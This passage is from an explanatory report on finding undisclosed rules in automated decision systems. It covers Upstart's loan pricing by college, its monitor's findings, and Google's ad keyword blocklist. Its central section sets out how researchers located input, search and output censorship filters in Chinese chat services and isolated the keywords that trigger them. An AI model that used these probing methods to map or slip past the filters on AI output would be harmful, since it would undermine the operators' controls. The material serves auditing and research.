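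However, the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" with no such theory behind them. A knockout rule that refuses everyone without a green card produces no estimate, so it probably falls outside the definition. A cut-off that the vendor derived from data on loan defaults is less clear. A bank could also reasonably treat a model and the rules around it as one system. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the narrower definition is meant to reduce the number of systems the guidance covers.

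The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, though it says banks should use their own risk management to guide how they control tools it leaves out. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, rescinded its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring in the same announcement. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators also plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

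A bank could follow this guidance closely and validate a vendor's scoring model every year without ever asking which applicants the product refuses before scoring them. Earnest's inventory would provide that information, but the settlement binds only Earnest, so a bank that wants the same list from a vendor has to ask for it in the contract.

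## Upstart: loan applications that differed only in the college

Upstart is a vendor to banks. Its online lending platform decides who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and its partner banks lend the money. Upstart has said publicly that it considers education, but its model is proprietary, so outsiders can't look up how much a particular college counts.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit, repeatedly entered an invented applicant's details into Upstart's public rate tool to get loan quotes, changing only his college. The Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) describes him as a 24-year-old New Yorker with a computer science degree who had worked as an analyst for five months, earned $50,000, had $5,000 in savings and wanted $30,000 to refinance his student loans. KPBS (2020), a public broadcaster, reported that the Center chose Upstart partly because it was easy to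 get offers on the company's website.

The Center published the results for three colleges: New York University (NYU), Howard University, which is historically Black, and New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students. For a five-year loan, Upstart quoted:

| College | Yearly cost including fees (APR) | Origination fee | Total repaid | Extra cost compared with NYU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
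| NYU | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 | none |
| New Mexico State | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 | $1,724 |
| Howard | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 | $3,499 |

The last column gives the Center's own figures, which differ from its totals by a dollar or two. The fee comes out of the $30,000, so the Howard graduate would also have received $729 less than the NYU graduate. On a three-year loan, the Howard graduate would have repaid only $583 more.

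The Center also compared two Wells Fargo student loans and found that a community college student would pay $1,134 more on $10,000 than a student at a four-year university. The reason was public because the bank advertised a separate loan for community colleges at different rates. Upstart, however, offered everyone the same product. Kat Welbeck, the Center's civil rights counsel, told the public radio station WSHU (2020) that the Center could find no explanation for the gap at Upstart other than the college.

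### Upstart's objections

In *Upstart’s Commitment to Fair Lending*, Upstart co-founder Paul Gu replied that one person had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months, during which that person's credit report had changed, and that the Center had picked the three results that best suited its argument. He added that the model considers groups of similar schools, not individual ones.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the first report by a law firm that later monitored the company, gives more of Upstart's reply. Upstart said its model had changed during the test too, and that the two changes together explained about half of the price differences. It also said the Howard graduate had received a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants.

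The Center answered that the credit score did not change in any relevant way during the period its results covered. Its leader, Seth Frotman, said repeat tests gave similar results, according to Bloomberg's *Lender Disputes Accusations of Discrimination Based on College* (2020).

The timing objection is reasonable, but even on Upstart's account, timing explains only about half of the gap, leaving roughly $1,750 for the Howard graduate. The Center could have addressed the objection by requesting quotes for NYU, then Howard, then NYU again within the same hour. If the two NYU quotes matched, a change in the credit report or the model would have been very unlikely to explain the gap.

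The objection that the Center selectively reported its quotes is harder to judge. Twenty-six quotes make 325 possible pairs, and some pairs would show a large gap even if prices had changed only with time. But Upstart says Howard was in the middle of the list, and a tester looking for the most dramatic result would not have picked a college there. The Center wrote that its findings were consistent across the colleges it tried. Readers could have checked this if it had published all 26 quotes with their dates.

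Gu also wrote that Upstart approves 46% more graduates of schools such as Howard than a traditional model would, at rates 18% lower. But a Howard graduate could do better at Upstart than at a traditional lender and still pay more there than an otherwise identical NYU graduate. The Center had already made this criticism of the simulated comparisons that Upstart gave the CFPB.

### What 26 quotes can show about a rule

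All three applicants received offers, so the college did not trigger a knockout rule for this borrower. A fixed surcharge for certain colleges also looks unlikely, because it would have added the same number of percentage points to the three-year and five-year rates. Calculated from the repayments, the Howard graduate's interest rate was about one point higher than the NYU graduate's on the three-year loan and more than 3.5 points higher on the five-year loan.

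The three published quotes can't show how the college affected the price. The price might have depended on each college's own record, on a group the college belonged to, or on a weight the model had learned for something that differs between colleges, such as graduates' incomes.

All 26 quotes, taken on one day, could have distinguished some of these. Upstart later said it sorted about 2,700 schools into eight groups. If the group was the model's only information about a college, any two colleges in the same group would produce identical quotes, and 26 colleges could produce at most eight different quotes. A model that used each college's own figures would probably have produced many more.

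A tester who guessed how Upstart ordered the colleges could also have found the boundaries where the loan price changes. With 2,700 colleges in order, bisecting between a college that gets a low quote and one that gets a high quote finds a boundary in at most 12 quotes. The hard part is guessing the order, which Upstart disclosed when senators asked.

### How colleges entered the model

Five Democratic senators wrote to Upstart on 13 February 2020, about a week after the Center published its results. Upstart answered 15 days later that it grouped schools by the average SAT or ACT scores of their incoming students, and that the model used the group as an input. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half of this ranking. In a review published by the Office of Senator Warren, Senate Democrats wrote that Howard graduates presumably faced a higher price because of the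 school's lower average score.

Someone at Upstart chose to group colleges by test scores, but the model learned from past loans how much weight to give the groups, alongside well over a thousand other inputs. The grouping did not fix or override anyone's result, so it was not an undisclosed rule in the sense used here. At Earnest, by contrast, people chose to use the college default rate and also set its weight.

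Later in 2020 Upstart stopped using test scores and began grouping schools by their graduates' average income. It also added an adjustment for what it calls minority-serving institutions, which it defines as schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial minority. In effect, the adjustment is

$$\text{adjusted income} = \text{school's income} \times \frac{\text{average income, other schools}}{\text{average income, minority-serving schools}}.$$

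Suppose graduates of minority-serving schools earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $50,000. A minority-serving school whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so Upstart treats it like a school in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

This adjustment has a threshold, so a school with the same graduate income but only 79% of its students from one minority would stay at $44,000. By the Center's demographic figures, about 89% of Howard's students were Black and about 59% of New Mexico State's were Hispanic, so Howard would qualify and New Mexico State would not. Under federal law, a college counts as Hispanic-serving if at least 25% of its students are Hispanic. Upstart said the federal definitions would have included too many schools, such as many University of California campuses.

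### What the monitor found with inside access

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the Center in pressing Upstart over its use of education. In December 2020 the three agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm would consult all sides and then choose suitable tests of the model's lending outcomes (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

Relman Colfax's second report (2021) sets out the path that an application takes:

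1. Upstart checks it against the partner banks' own criteria, such as a minimum credit score, permanent US residence and no recent bankruptcy. Anyone who fails every bank's criteria gets no offer.
2. The learned model predicts the chances that the applicant will default or repay early.
3. A pricing engine turns those predictions into an APR.
4. If the APR is above the maximum of every eligible bank, Upstart declines the application.

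The Center's applicant passed all four steps, so the Center learned nothing from its test about the rules in the first and last steps. Together, the last two steps can lead to a refusal because of a learned weight. If the highest maximum were 20%, the Center's applicant would have received a loan as an NYU graduate but been refused one as a Howard graduate.

The monitor also received a list of the available inputs. The education inputs included the year of the applicant's latest degree, the highest level reached, and whether the applicant was attending a coding bootcamp that Upstart had reviewed. An outside tester probably wouldn't have thought of the bootcamp input.

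The firm then compared outcomes between groups, estimating applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. It looked for approval ratios below 0.90, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule. In early 2021, only the ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants fell below 0.90, and it did so again in later data. The public reports don't give the exact ratios. Differences in APR were too small to meet the monitor's standard for concern.

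These comparisons did not adjust for creditworthiness, and Relman Colfax stressed that they did not by themselves show a violation of the law. Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The monitor also checked whether any input was a proxy for race. It trained simple models to guess borrowers' race from Upstart's inputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.495 and 0.480, compared with 0.434 for guessing from the racial mix alone. No single input was a strong predictor. Even with inside access, the monitor could not rule out with this method that Upstart's model combined harmless inputs into a proxy for race.

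For age, however, Relman Colfax's third report (2022) found that the inputs raised the score for guessing whether a borrower was 62 or older from 0.062 to 0.557. Further tests suggested that the inputs also helped to predict repayment within each age group, so they were probably not just substitutes for age.

To limit the risk, Upstart caps some time-related inputs, such as years since graduation, and treats every value beyond the cap as equal to it. This is another explicit rule, and a tester might detect it from outside by moving the graduation year back one year at a time, since the quote would stop changing at the cap. The quote could also level off because of the model itself, so the tester would still have to ask Upstart.

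### Where the monitor and Upstart disagreed

Relman Colfax searched for versions of the model that would reduce the disparity for Black applicants while predicting repayment about as well. The best candidate within its limits, Model 2, was 4.8 points worse on Upstart's error measure. Applicants would have accepted 3.7% more loans, and investors' expected profit would have fallen by 3.6%. Model 4 would have raised every group's approval ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was 15.3 points worse and it would have cut expected profit by 12.2%.

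The monitor estimated that chance alone could plausibly make the existing model's error up to 10 points worse, and considered any alternative within that range good enough. By this standard, Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. Upstart instead wanted to compare the two models directly and test whether the difference was statistically reliable.

Upstart's method is better at detecting a small difference, but the monitor argued that a small difference may not matter in practice. In one experiment, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same years as its training data was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor was somewhat cautious about this result because it had used later data to help choose which inputs to remove. A 3.6% fall in profit might also matter a good deal to an investor.

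Upstart and Relman Colfax never settled this disagreement. Relman Colfax had written in the first report that Upstart agreed to adopt its recommendations for the term of the agreement, but Upstart declined this one. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) warns that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one and elaborate testing may become "window-dressing." Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 standard for starting a search, but it planned to use its newest search technique only when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost.

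### The outside test and the inside review compared

| Question | The Center's quotes | The monitor's review |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing the college change the price? | Apparently, by up to $3,499, though Upstart attributes about half to other changes | Took no position on the Center's test |
| How does the college enter the model? | Not visible | By group, based on graduates' incomes, with an adjustment at 80% |
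| Which other education inputs are there? | Not tested | Graduation year, level of degree, reviewed bootcamps |
| Are there rules around the model? | Not visible | Banks' entry criteria and maximum APRs |
| Do average outcomes differ by race? | Not visible | Yes, in approvals for Black applicants |
| Could a less unequal model work? | Not visible | Probably, but Upstart disputed the standard |
| How long did it take? | Two and a half months | More than three years |

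The monitor learned far more, but it did not test the effect of dropping the admission scores or adding the adjustment. Its reports therefore don't show whether the gap between Howard and NYU, which started the dispute, has closed. Someone with access to the model could have changed the college in thousands of real applications while holding everything else fixed. That test would have been as clear as the Center's, with a sample large enough to answer Upstart's objections.

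Testing with inside access was also slow. Relman Colfax reported that the safeguards protecting Upstart's confidential information made its tests much more laborious than a company's own tests would be. Upstart updated its model before the firm had finished analysing Model 2, so the firm recommended its method for future versions instead of Model 2.

### What a partner bank could have done

A bank considering Upstart before 2020 could have run the Center's test under better conditions. It could have asked for a test environment with one fixed version of the model and one made-up credit file, which would have removed both changes that Upstart blamed. Getting a quote for each of fifty colleges would then have shown whether the college affected the quote and whether some colleges got the same one. The bank should also include some applicants close to the cut-off, as with Earnest's weighted inputs.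 Here the cut-off is the bank's own maximum APR.

A bank's maximum also affects where it will find gaps. Relman Colfax noted that a bank with a low maximum may see larger gaps in approvals, while a bank with a high one may see them in prices. The monitor used a bank with the most permissive maximum, so another bank can't assume that the same ratios apply to its customers.

Quotes would not have revealed the admission scores with any certainty, because colleges with high scores tend to have high graduate incomes too. For that the bank had to ask:

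- Which inputs describe an applicant's education, and which does the current version use?
- Which group is each college in, and what determines the group?
- Does the software adjust, cap or replace any input before the model receives it?
- Which criteria can refuse an applicant before or after the model runs, and who set each one?

Upstart could answer all of these without handing over its model. Asking the third question today should reveal the 80% adjustment and the caps on time-related inputs. The bank could then test the adjustment by comparing two colleges with similar graduate incomes, one on each side of 80%.

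For its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, Upstart simulated decisions on everyone who applied in 2025, under its own model and under a traditional one. As in 2020, that comparison doesn't show a bank what happens when only the college changes, so Upstart's published statistics can't substitute for testing that directly. Banks also face less federal pressure to ask about this now that the CFPB has changed its lending regulation, as of July 2026.

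If a bank tested only before signing, its results would soon apply to an outdated model, as the monitor's did. The bank needs to know when Upstart changes the model or regroups the colleges, so that it can request the same fifty quotes again.

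## Keyword filters around Chinese chat services

A chat service is easier to test than Upstart's loan platform, because a new conversation starts without a credit report or other history. In March 2025, researchers in the United States sent thousands of questions to five Chinese chat services and could often tell at which step a filter had acted.

Chinese regulations make companies responsible for what their chat services generate, and the government must approve a service before its public launch. Companies must also maintain a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The lists are not public. A business that builds a product on one of these services therefore knows that keyword filters exist but not what they contain, and any entry the vendor hasn't told it about is an undisclosed rule.

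### 240 questions, five times each

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and Qwen (Alibaba). With help from three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 politically sensitive questions and wrote each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They sent all 240 versions to every service five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, for a total of 6,000 tests.

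A program typed each question into a new conversation and recorded what appeared on screen. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the company's servers. This was still black-box access, since they saw only what the services sent them, but the services sent much more than they displayed. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate output.

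Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The researchers chose the questions to provoke blocking, so these figures don't indicate how often an ordinary user would trigger a filter.

### Blocks at input, search and output

All five services can search the web before they answer. The researchers worked out where a block had happened from how far the server had got with the request.

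An input block comes before any search or answer. Qwen returned an error that gave the stage as "input," and DeepSeek and Kimi returned an error that named a content filter. A block at the search stage usually comes after the server has sent a list of web pages but before it has sent any of the answer. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi all blocked requests this way, though Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before the search results arrived.

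An output block comes after the server has begun sending the answer. Fortune (2025) had already described DeepSeek typing out information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleting it and suggesting another topic. In the traffic, such a block appeared as a stream of text followed by an error.

Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no explicit errors, so the researchers had to infer the stage at which a block occurred from other signs. They counted an input block on Baidu-Chat when a pop-up suggested changing the subject and neither a search nor an answer had started. Baidu-Chat's output blocks were harder to recognise because the server sent the whole answer but the browser displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. The researchers ruled out a slow browser as the cause because the same questions produced cut-off answers across repeated runs.

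A buyer who watched only the screen would miss most of these distinctions. DeepSeek's input blocks, for example, look the same as its output blocks or the model's own refusals.

### Why repeated results point to a fixed rule

When DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a question at input, it did so in all five runs. Output blocks were much less consistent. The services blocked output for 349 questions, counting a question once for each service that blocked it, but did so every time for only 29 of them.

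As with a noisy résumé screener, results that never vary suggest that something other than the model is deciding. Qwen blocked 33 of the 240 versions at input, each of them five times. Suppose that there had been no filter and that the model had simply refused each of these with a probability of 90%. The chance of it refusing all 33 in all five runs would have been

$$\left(0.9^5\right)^{33} \approx 3 \times 10^{-8}.$$

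A separate component that always treats the same text the same way is a far better explanation. It could be a list of words, but it could also be a trained classifier with a fixed cut-off, which normally gives the same result for the same text.

A fixed rule could also produce the irregular output blocks, because the filter receives a different answer each time. Suppose it blocks every answer that contains a certain name, and the model uses that name in 70% of its answers to a question. The chance of five blocks in five runs would be only 17%. DeepSeek's output filter reliably blocked "Who is the leader of China?", which is hard to answer without naming Xi. The best questions for testing an output filter are therefore those with only one natural answer. If the server sends the text of blocked answers, the tester should also save it and look for words that appear in every blocked answer and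 in no unblocked one.

DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen each blocked exactly the same questions at input in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but usually answered both in Chinese. Translation changes the words but keeps the meaning, so these differences suggest that the filter depends on wording, although a classifier trained on uneven amounts of English and Chinese could produce a similar pattern. Either way, a buyer who tests a product in one language learns little about how it behaves in others.

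### Finding the words that cause a block

Every question that the input filter blocked contained at least one combination of words that was enough to trigger the filter by itself. To find these combinations, Ablove and colleagues used software to pick out names of people, places and organisations. In the 27% of questions where it found none, their experts chose the terms. The researchers then sent the service every combination of the terms. Four terms make only 15 combinations, so the method is quick for a short question. It would take far too many messages for a long text, and it fails if nobody picks the right terms.

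Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, developed a more general method through its work on the Chinese chat app WeChat. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), its researchers collected 26,821 keywords from the blocklists of other Chinese apps and pasted a few hundred at a time into a WeChat group chat. If a message failed to arrive, they repeatedly halved its list of keywords to find the ones that triggered the block.

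They found 174 triggers, of which 95 were single phrases and 79 were combinations. One combination was "June 4" (the date of the Tiananmen massacre), "student" and "democracy movement." WeChat delivered each of these separately but blocked a harmless message that mentioned a birthday on June 4, being a student and reading a book about democracy movements.

Simple bisection fails on a combination like this one. If its parts are in different halves of the message, WeChat delivers both halves, and the tester has no blocked half to divide further. Citizen Lab published an algorithm in 2019 that avoids this problem and explained it in *Missing Links* (2023). The tester shortens the message only from the end and, after finding a trigger word, includes it in every later message.

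For example, one version of the birthday message reads, "My birthday is on June 4. I am a student. I am reading a book about democracy movements." It has 16 words if "June 4" and "democracy movements" count as one word each. The trigger words are numbers 5, 9 and 16, but the tester doesn't know that yet.

| What the tester wants to know | Words sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole message fail? | 1–16 | blocked |
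| How much of the end can go? | 1–8; 1–12; 1–14; 1–15 | all delivered |
| Is word 16 enough? | 16 | delivered |
| How much of the rest can go? | 1–8 with 16 | delivered |
| | 1–12 with 16; 1–10 with 16; 1–9 with 16 | all blocked |
| Are words 9 and 16 enough? | 9 and 16 | delivered |
| How much of the rest can go? | 1–4 with 9 and 16 | delivered |
| | 1–6 with 9 and 16; 1–5 with 9 and 16 | both blocked |
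| Are words 5, 9 and 16 enough? | 5, 9 and 16 | blocked |

Removing only word 16, "democracy movements," gets the message through, so it must be part of the trigger. With that word always included, the shortest opening part of the message that is still blocked ends at word 9, "student." The same search then finds "June 4." The tester has sent 15 messages, whereas trying every word, pair and triple could have taken 696.

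Citizen Lab's algorithm works on characters instead of words, partly because Chinese has no spaces between words. It also finds where each keyword begins, which can prevent mistakes about why text is censored. In 2022 a journalist noticed that Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, was censoring searches for "potato," and linked this to a Chinese nickname for Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister. Citizen Lab found that Weibo blocked the English word because its first three letters, "pot," are slang for marijuana.

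The method assumes that adding text never unblocks a message. That is true of a plain blocklist, but surrounding words can change a classifier's rating. A tester should therefore check whether the combination is still blocked in several unrelated sentences. Changing the word order is also worthwhile, because WeChat blocked its combinations in any order but blocked "June 4 Memorial" only as an unbroken phrase. Citizen Lab's *censored keyword isolation* code, which first accompanied a 2019 paper by Xiong and Knockel, has separate versions for rules that depend on order and rules that don't.

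### When a product blocks silently

By 2016 WeChat no longer told users when it blocked a message, so the researchers needed accounts at both ends of the conversation. Search engines posed a harder problem for the 2023 study, because an empty page of results can mean either censorship or no matches.

Citizen Lab detected censored phrases by running searches that should always return results. On Microsoft's Bing, the researchers searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the phrase they were testing. Plenty of pages contain "microsoft," so an empty results page meant that Bing had censored the phrase. They found more than 60,000 rules this way on eight search platforms in China. A buyer can adapt the method to other products by adding a suspected phrase to an input that reliably gets a response.

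The platforms occasionally gave inconsistent results, perhaps because some servers had slightly different keyword lists. The researchers therefore tested each combination twice more over about three hours before accepting it.

The choice of test account can also determine whether a tester finds a filter. WeChat filtered keywords only for accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, and kept filtering them if the user later linked the account to a foreign number. Someone sending the same messages from a Canadian account would have found no filtering. The five chat services didn't seem to work this way. Ablove and colleagues saw the same consistent input blocking when they tried the services in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, and they also ran into the filters from the United States.

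### Filters and trained refusals

A chat service can also fail to answer because its model has learned to refuse. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on the 30 questions Pan and Xu considered less sensitive.

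These rates don't show whether filters or training caused the models' refusals. Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces, where a company may apply different filters from those in its consumer app. They also didn't measure cases in which a service shut down a whole conversation.

The content of a reply sometimes shows whether it came from the model or a filter. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A filter that deletes text or substitutes a standard message can't produce a false biography, so this answer must have come from the model. The error may reflect censored training data or ordinary gaps in the model's knowledge.

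Consistency is also useful evidence here. Some of the refusals that Ablove and colleagues recorded arrived like normal answers, with no sign of a filter in the traffic. On average, a question that drew such a refusal did so in only about three of five runs. However, each service tended to reuse the same sentences, and DeepSeek gave one apology 36 times. Fixed wording can indicate a rule in a résumé screener, but it is weak evidence of one in a chat product because models learn stock phrases.

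Training can also change an answer without producing a refusal. The researchers asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. One answer described his departure as a normal personnel change, while the other four reported that he had been dismissed and mentioned an alleged affair. A filter could have caused the misleading answer only if it treated the same question differently from one run to the next.

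### Comparing a hosted service with open weights

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own computers without the filters on the company's service. A tester can send the same questions several times to their own copy and to the hosted service. If the copy answers normally and the hosted service blocks every time, the cause is probably outside the model. If both refuse about equally often, training is the likelier cause.

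The China Media Project used OpenRouter, an outside provider, to ask DeepSeek's R1-0528 model to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The model recommended none and gave a stock answer about the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures. Since the question did not go through DeepSeek's own chat service, training is a more plausible cause than that service's filters. An outside host can add its own instructions or filters, so testing a self-hosted copy of the model is cleaner.

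The comparison is only fair if the hosted service and the local copy use the same version of the model. Web search should be off in the hosted service, because the pages it finds can change the answer. Even then, a difference in the answers could come from either the system prompt or a filter. A tester who knows the system prompt can give it to the local copy and see if the difference disappears.

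One can also compare two hosts of the same model. Ablove and colleagues mention in their conference talk that Baidu-Chat began offering DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. If Baidu-Chat and DeepSeek run the same version but block different questions, the companies' own additions probably explain the difference.

If the hosted service and the local copy both give slanted answers, the slant may come from the training data, without anyone having written a rule. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that an open-weight model gave more favourable answers about China's political institutions and leaders after further training on Chinese state-coordinated media.

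This comparison is also useful outside China, because many vendors build products on open-weight models. A buyer who knows which model a vendor uses can run a copy and compare its answers with the product's. If a customer service assistant never discusses refunds but the plain model discusses them readily, the vendor has probably added a restriction.

### Words or meanings?

The evidence so far suggests that input filters match words. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* concludes, by contrast, that DeepSeek's filter blocks certain meanings, whatever the wording. In November 2025 Gazzetta's testers asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labour rights in Traditional Chinese, and the service deleted some answers midway. The testers also compared versions of the same content with different framing. DeepSeek would discuss strikes but deleted text about independent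 trade unions that connected workers across factories. It let through a neutral description of official complaint channels and removed one that called them theatre.

The two findings can both be right, because they concern different filters. Ablove and colleagues found the word combinations in the filter on users' questions, while Gazzetta saw answers being deleted. A company could easily check questions against a simple word list and run a classifier on answers. The filters may also have changed in the eight months between the tests.

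Gazzetta's examples don't rule out a word list, though. Each pair differs in many words, and the blocked versions contain politically loaded phrases, such as "regime collapse" and "independent trade unions", that the permitted ones lack. A list containing those phrases, alone or in combination, would give the same results. Gazzetta showed that the word "strike" doesn't always cause a block, but a rule that blocks "strike" only alongside another word would produce that result too. The article doesn't say how often the testers repeated each example, which matters because output blocks are irregular.

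A better test would keep the phrase and change the meaning, as the birthday message did on WeChat. A question about Swedish labour law would probably lead DeepSeek to mention independent trade unions in a harmless context. If the service deleted that answer too, it would likely be using a word list. If it left the answer alone, a filter based on meaning would be more plausible, though the service could still be matching the phrase only when it appears with some other word.

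Likewise, a block triggered by just a few words is consistent with a keyword list but doesn't prove that there is one. A classifier trained to recognise questions about Tiananmen would probably also react to "Tiananmen 1989" on its own.

Companies have probably been using both keyword lists and machine learning. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* reports that Chinese platforms generally rely on keyword lists, some of which act only on combinations of keywords. In 2023, Citizen Lab had not seen machine learning used for political censorship in real time. But Pan and Xu quote a 2025 statement by China's internet regulator that two companies had improved their "semantic recognition models" to block political and pornographic content more accurately. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI tools doing the initial scans for human censors.

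A buyer can ask the vendor for a keyword filter's word list and search it for terms the buyer's own customers use. A classifier has no such list, so the buyer would need to ask for its categories and cut-offs and test it on real messages.

### What a buyer would have found

A company considering one of these services in early 2025 could have discovered the filtering in minutes by asking about Tiananmen. The rules that affect its own customers would have been harder to find. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A travel agency would be unlikely to anticipate that, but it could have found the problem by sending the service a few thousand past customer questions and repeating any that failed. If a question failed every time, that would suggest a filter, and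 the agency could then shorten the question to find the words responsible.

Such results go out of date quickly. According to Ablove and colleagues, all five services had changed since January 2025, so their figures describe the services only as of March 2025. Blocklists can also change with the news. In August 2016, during protests against a possible nuclear plant in Lianyungang, WeChat blocked a combination of four phrases about a strike there, but it had stopped by November.

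The study depended on text that the services send but don't intend to display, and Ablove and colleagues warn that the services might stop sending it. A tester would then see only the final message and would find it much harder to tell an input block from an output block.

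## Blocklists in American advertising, chat and moderation products

The tests of Chinese chat services relied on data that never appeared on the screen. Reporters at The Markup, a US news site that investigates technology, used similar data to find a blocklist in Google's advertising tool. Google then changed the tool's replies so that the same test no longer worked on new terms.

### Google's advertising keywords

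Advertisers can choose which YouTube videos carry their ads. They type a keyword into the Google Ads website, and it suggests related videos and channels. The page shows nothing if Google has blocked the keyword or if YouTube has no related videos, so an advertiser can't tell which has happened.

The data behind the page was more informative. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) describes how the reporters watched the website's network requests, found the undocumented interface that supplied the suggestions and queried it directly. It returned four kinds of reply:

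| Reply | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Up to 20 videos and 20 channels | Google allowed the term |
| Empty | The usual labels, but no videos or channels | YouTube had nothing related |
| Blocked | Only a pair of curly brackets | Google had blocked the term |
| Partially blocked | One video that did not exist, usually with real channels | Google had blocked part of the results |

The reporters worked out these meanings by sending terms whose status they could guess. Twenty random strings, which should match no videos, returned the empty reply. They also sent 150 terms from YouTube's examples of forbidden content, such as "selling firearms," and about three-quarters returned only the brackets. A buyer can test other products the same way by sending a few inputs that the product should obviously reject and comparing the raw replies with those for ordinary inputs.

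In November 2020, the reporters tested 86 well-known hate terms. Google blocked 28 and allowed 58. A companion test, described in The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021), used 62 terms about racial and social justice, mostly from lists that advocacy groups supplied. Google blocked 17 of these and partially blocked three.

Some of the results worked as paired tests. Google blocked "Black power" and "Black Lives Matter" but allowed "White power" and "White lives matter." It blocked "Muslim," "Christian," "Jewish" and "Buddhist" as single words, but when the reporters added "fashion" to each, it blocked only "Muslim fashion."

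Small changes in spelling showed how the list matched text. Google blocked "White nationalist" but not "White nationalists," so that entry apparently had to match exactly. It blocked "Muslim" as a separate word anywhere in a phrase, but allowed "muslimfashion." It blocked the letters "sex" even inside a longer word, so a search for "Essex gardens" would presumably have found nothing.

These results are better evidence of a word list than most of what researchers found in the Chinese services. A classifier based on meaning would be unlikely to treat a singular and its plural so differently. Google also confirmed that it used blocklists.

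### How Google closed the clue

After the reporters contacted Google, it blocked another 44 of the hate terms and 32 of the social justice terms. This raised the share of the social justice list that it fully or partially blocked from 32% to 84%. The newly blocked terms returned the same empty reply as random letters.

The Markup's conclusion that nobody could now tell a blocked term from one without videos is a little too strong. The reporters could still identify the new blocks because they had saved the earlier, full replies. For an untested term, an advertiser could compare the tool's suggestions with a YouTube search. If YouTube lists plenty of videos about "Black excellence" and the advertising tool suggests none, Google has probably blocked the term, although the tool might leave out videos for other reasons.

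After the reporters began showing their findings to outside experts, but before they approached Google, the company started blocking "fashion" with the other three religions too. The reporters don't know what prompted this, but it's safer for a tester to finish the tests and save the raw replies before discussing the results with anyone. The Markup published its data and code.

Getting past the keyword filter didn't guarantee that an ad would run. The reporters set up an ad on seven videos that the tool had suggested for "Whitegenocide," and Google marked the campaign as eligible, but three days later it had not shown the ad once. A Google spokesperson said that another layer of blocking stopped ads on videos associated with that term.

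YouTube responded in *In the news* that videos about topics such as Black Lives Matter can and do earn ad revenue. This is consistent with the findings, because the blocklist limited what advertisers could search for and did not by itself stop a video from carrying ads. The civil rights group Color of Change still demanded an independent racial equity audit, according to The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Civil Rights Group Demands Racial Equity Audit at Google* (2021).

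An advertiser could have found some of these rules earlier. A shop selling headscarves had good reason to search for "Muslim fashion" and could have compared the results with those for "Christian fashion" in a few seconds. But someone who saw an empty page would probably have assumed there were no suitable videos.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer." According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it started to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then erased the text and showed "I'm unable to produce a response." Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

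The abrupt stop suggested a filter outside the model. ChatGPT erased half an answer, much as DeepSeek's output filter did, while a trained refusal normally appears as ordinary text. ChatGPT also stopped at the names in any context, but a model would probably treat a name on a class list differently from a request for gossip.

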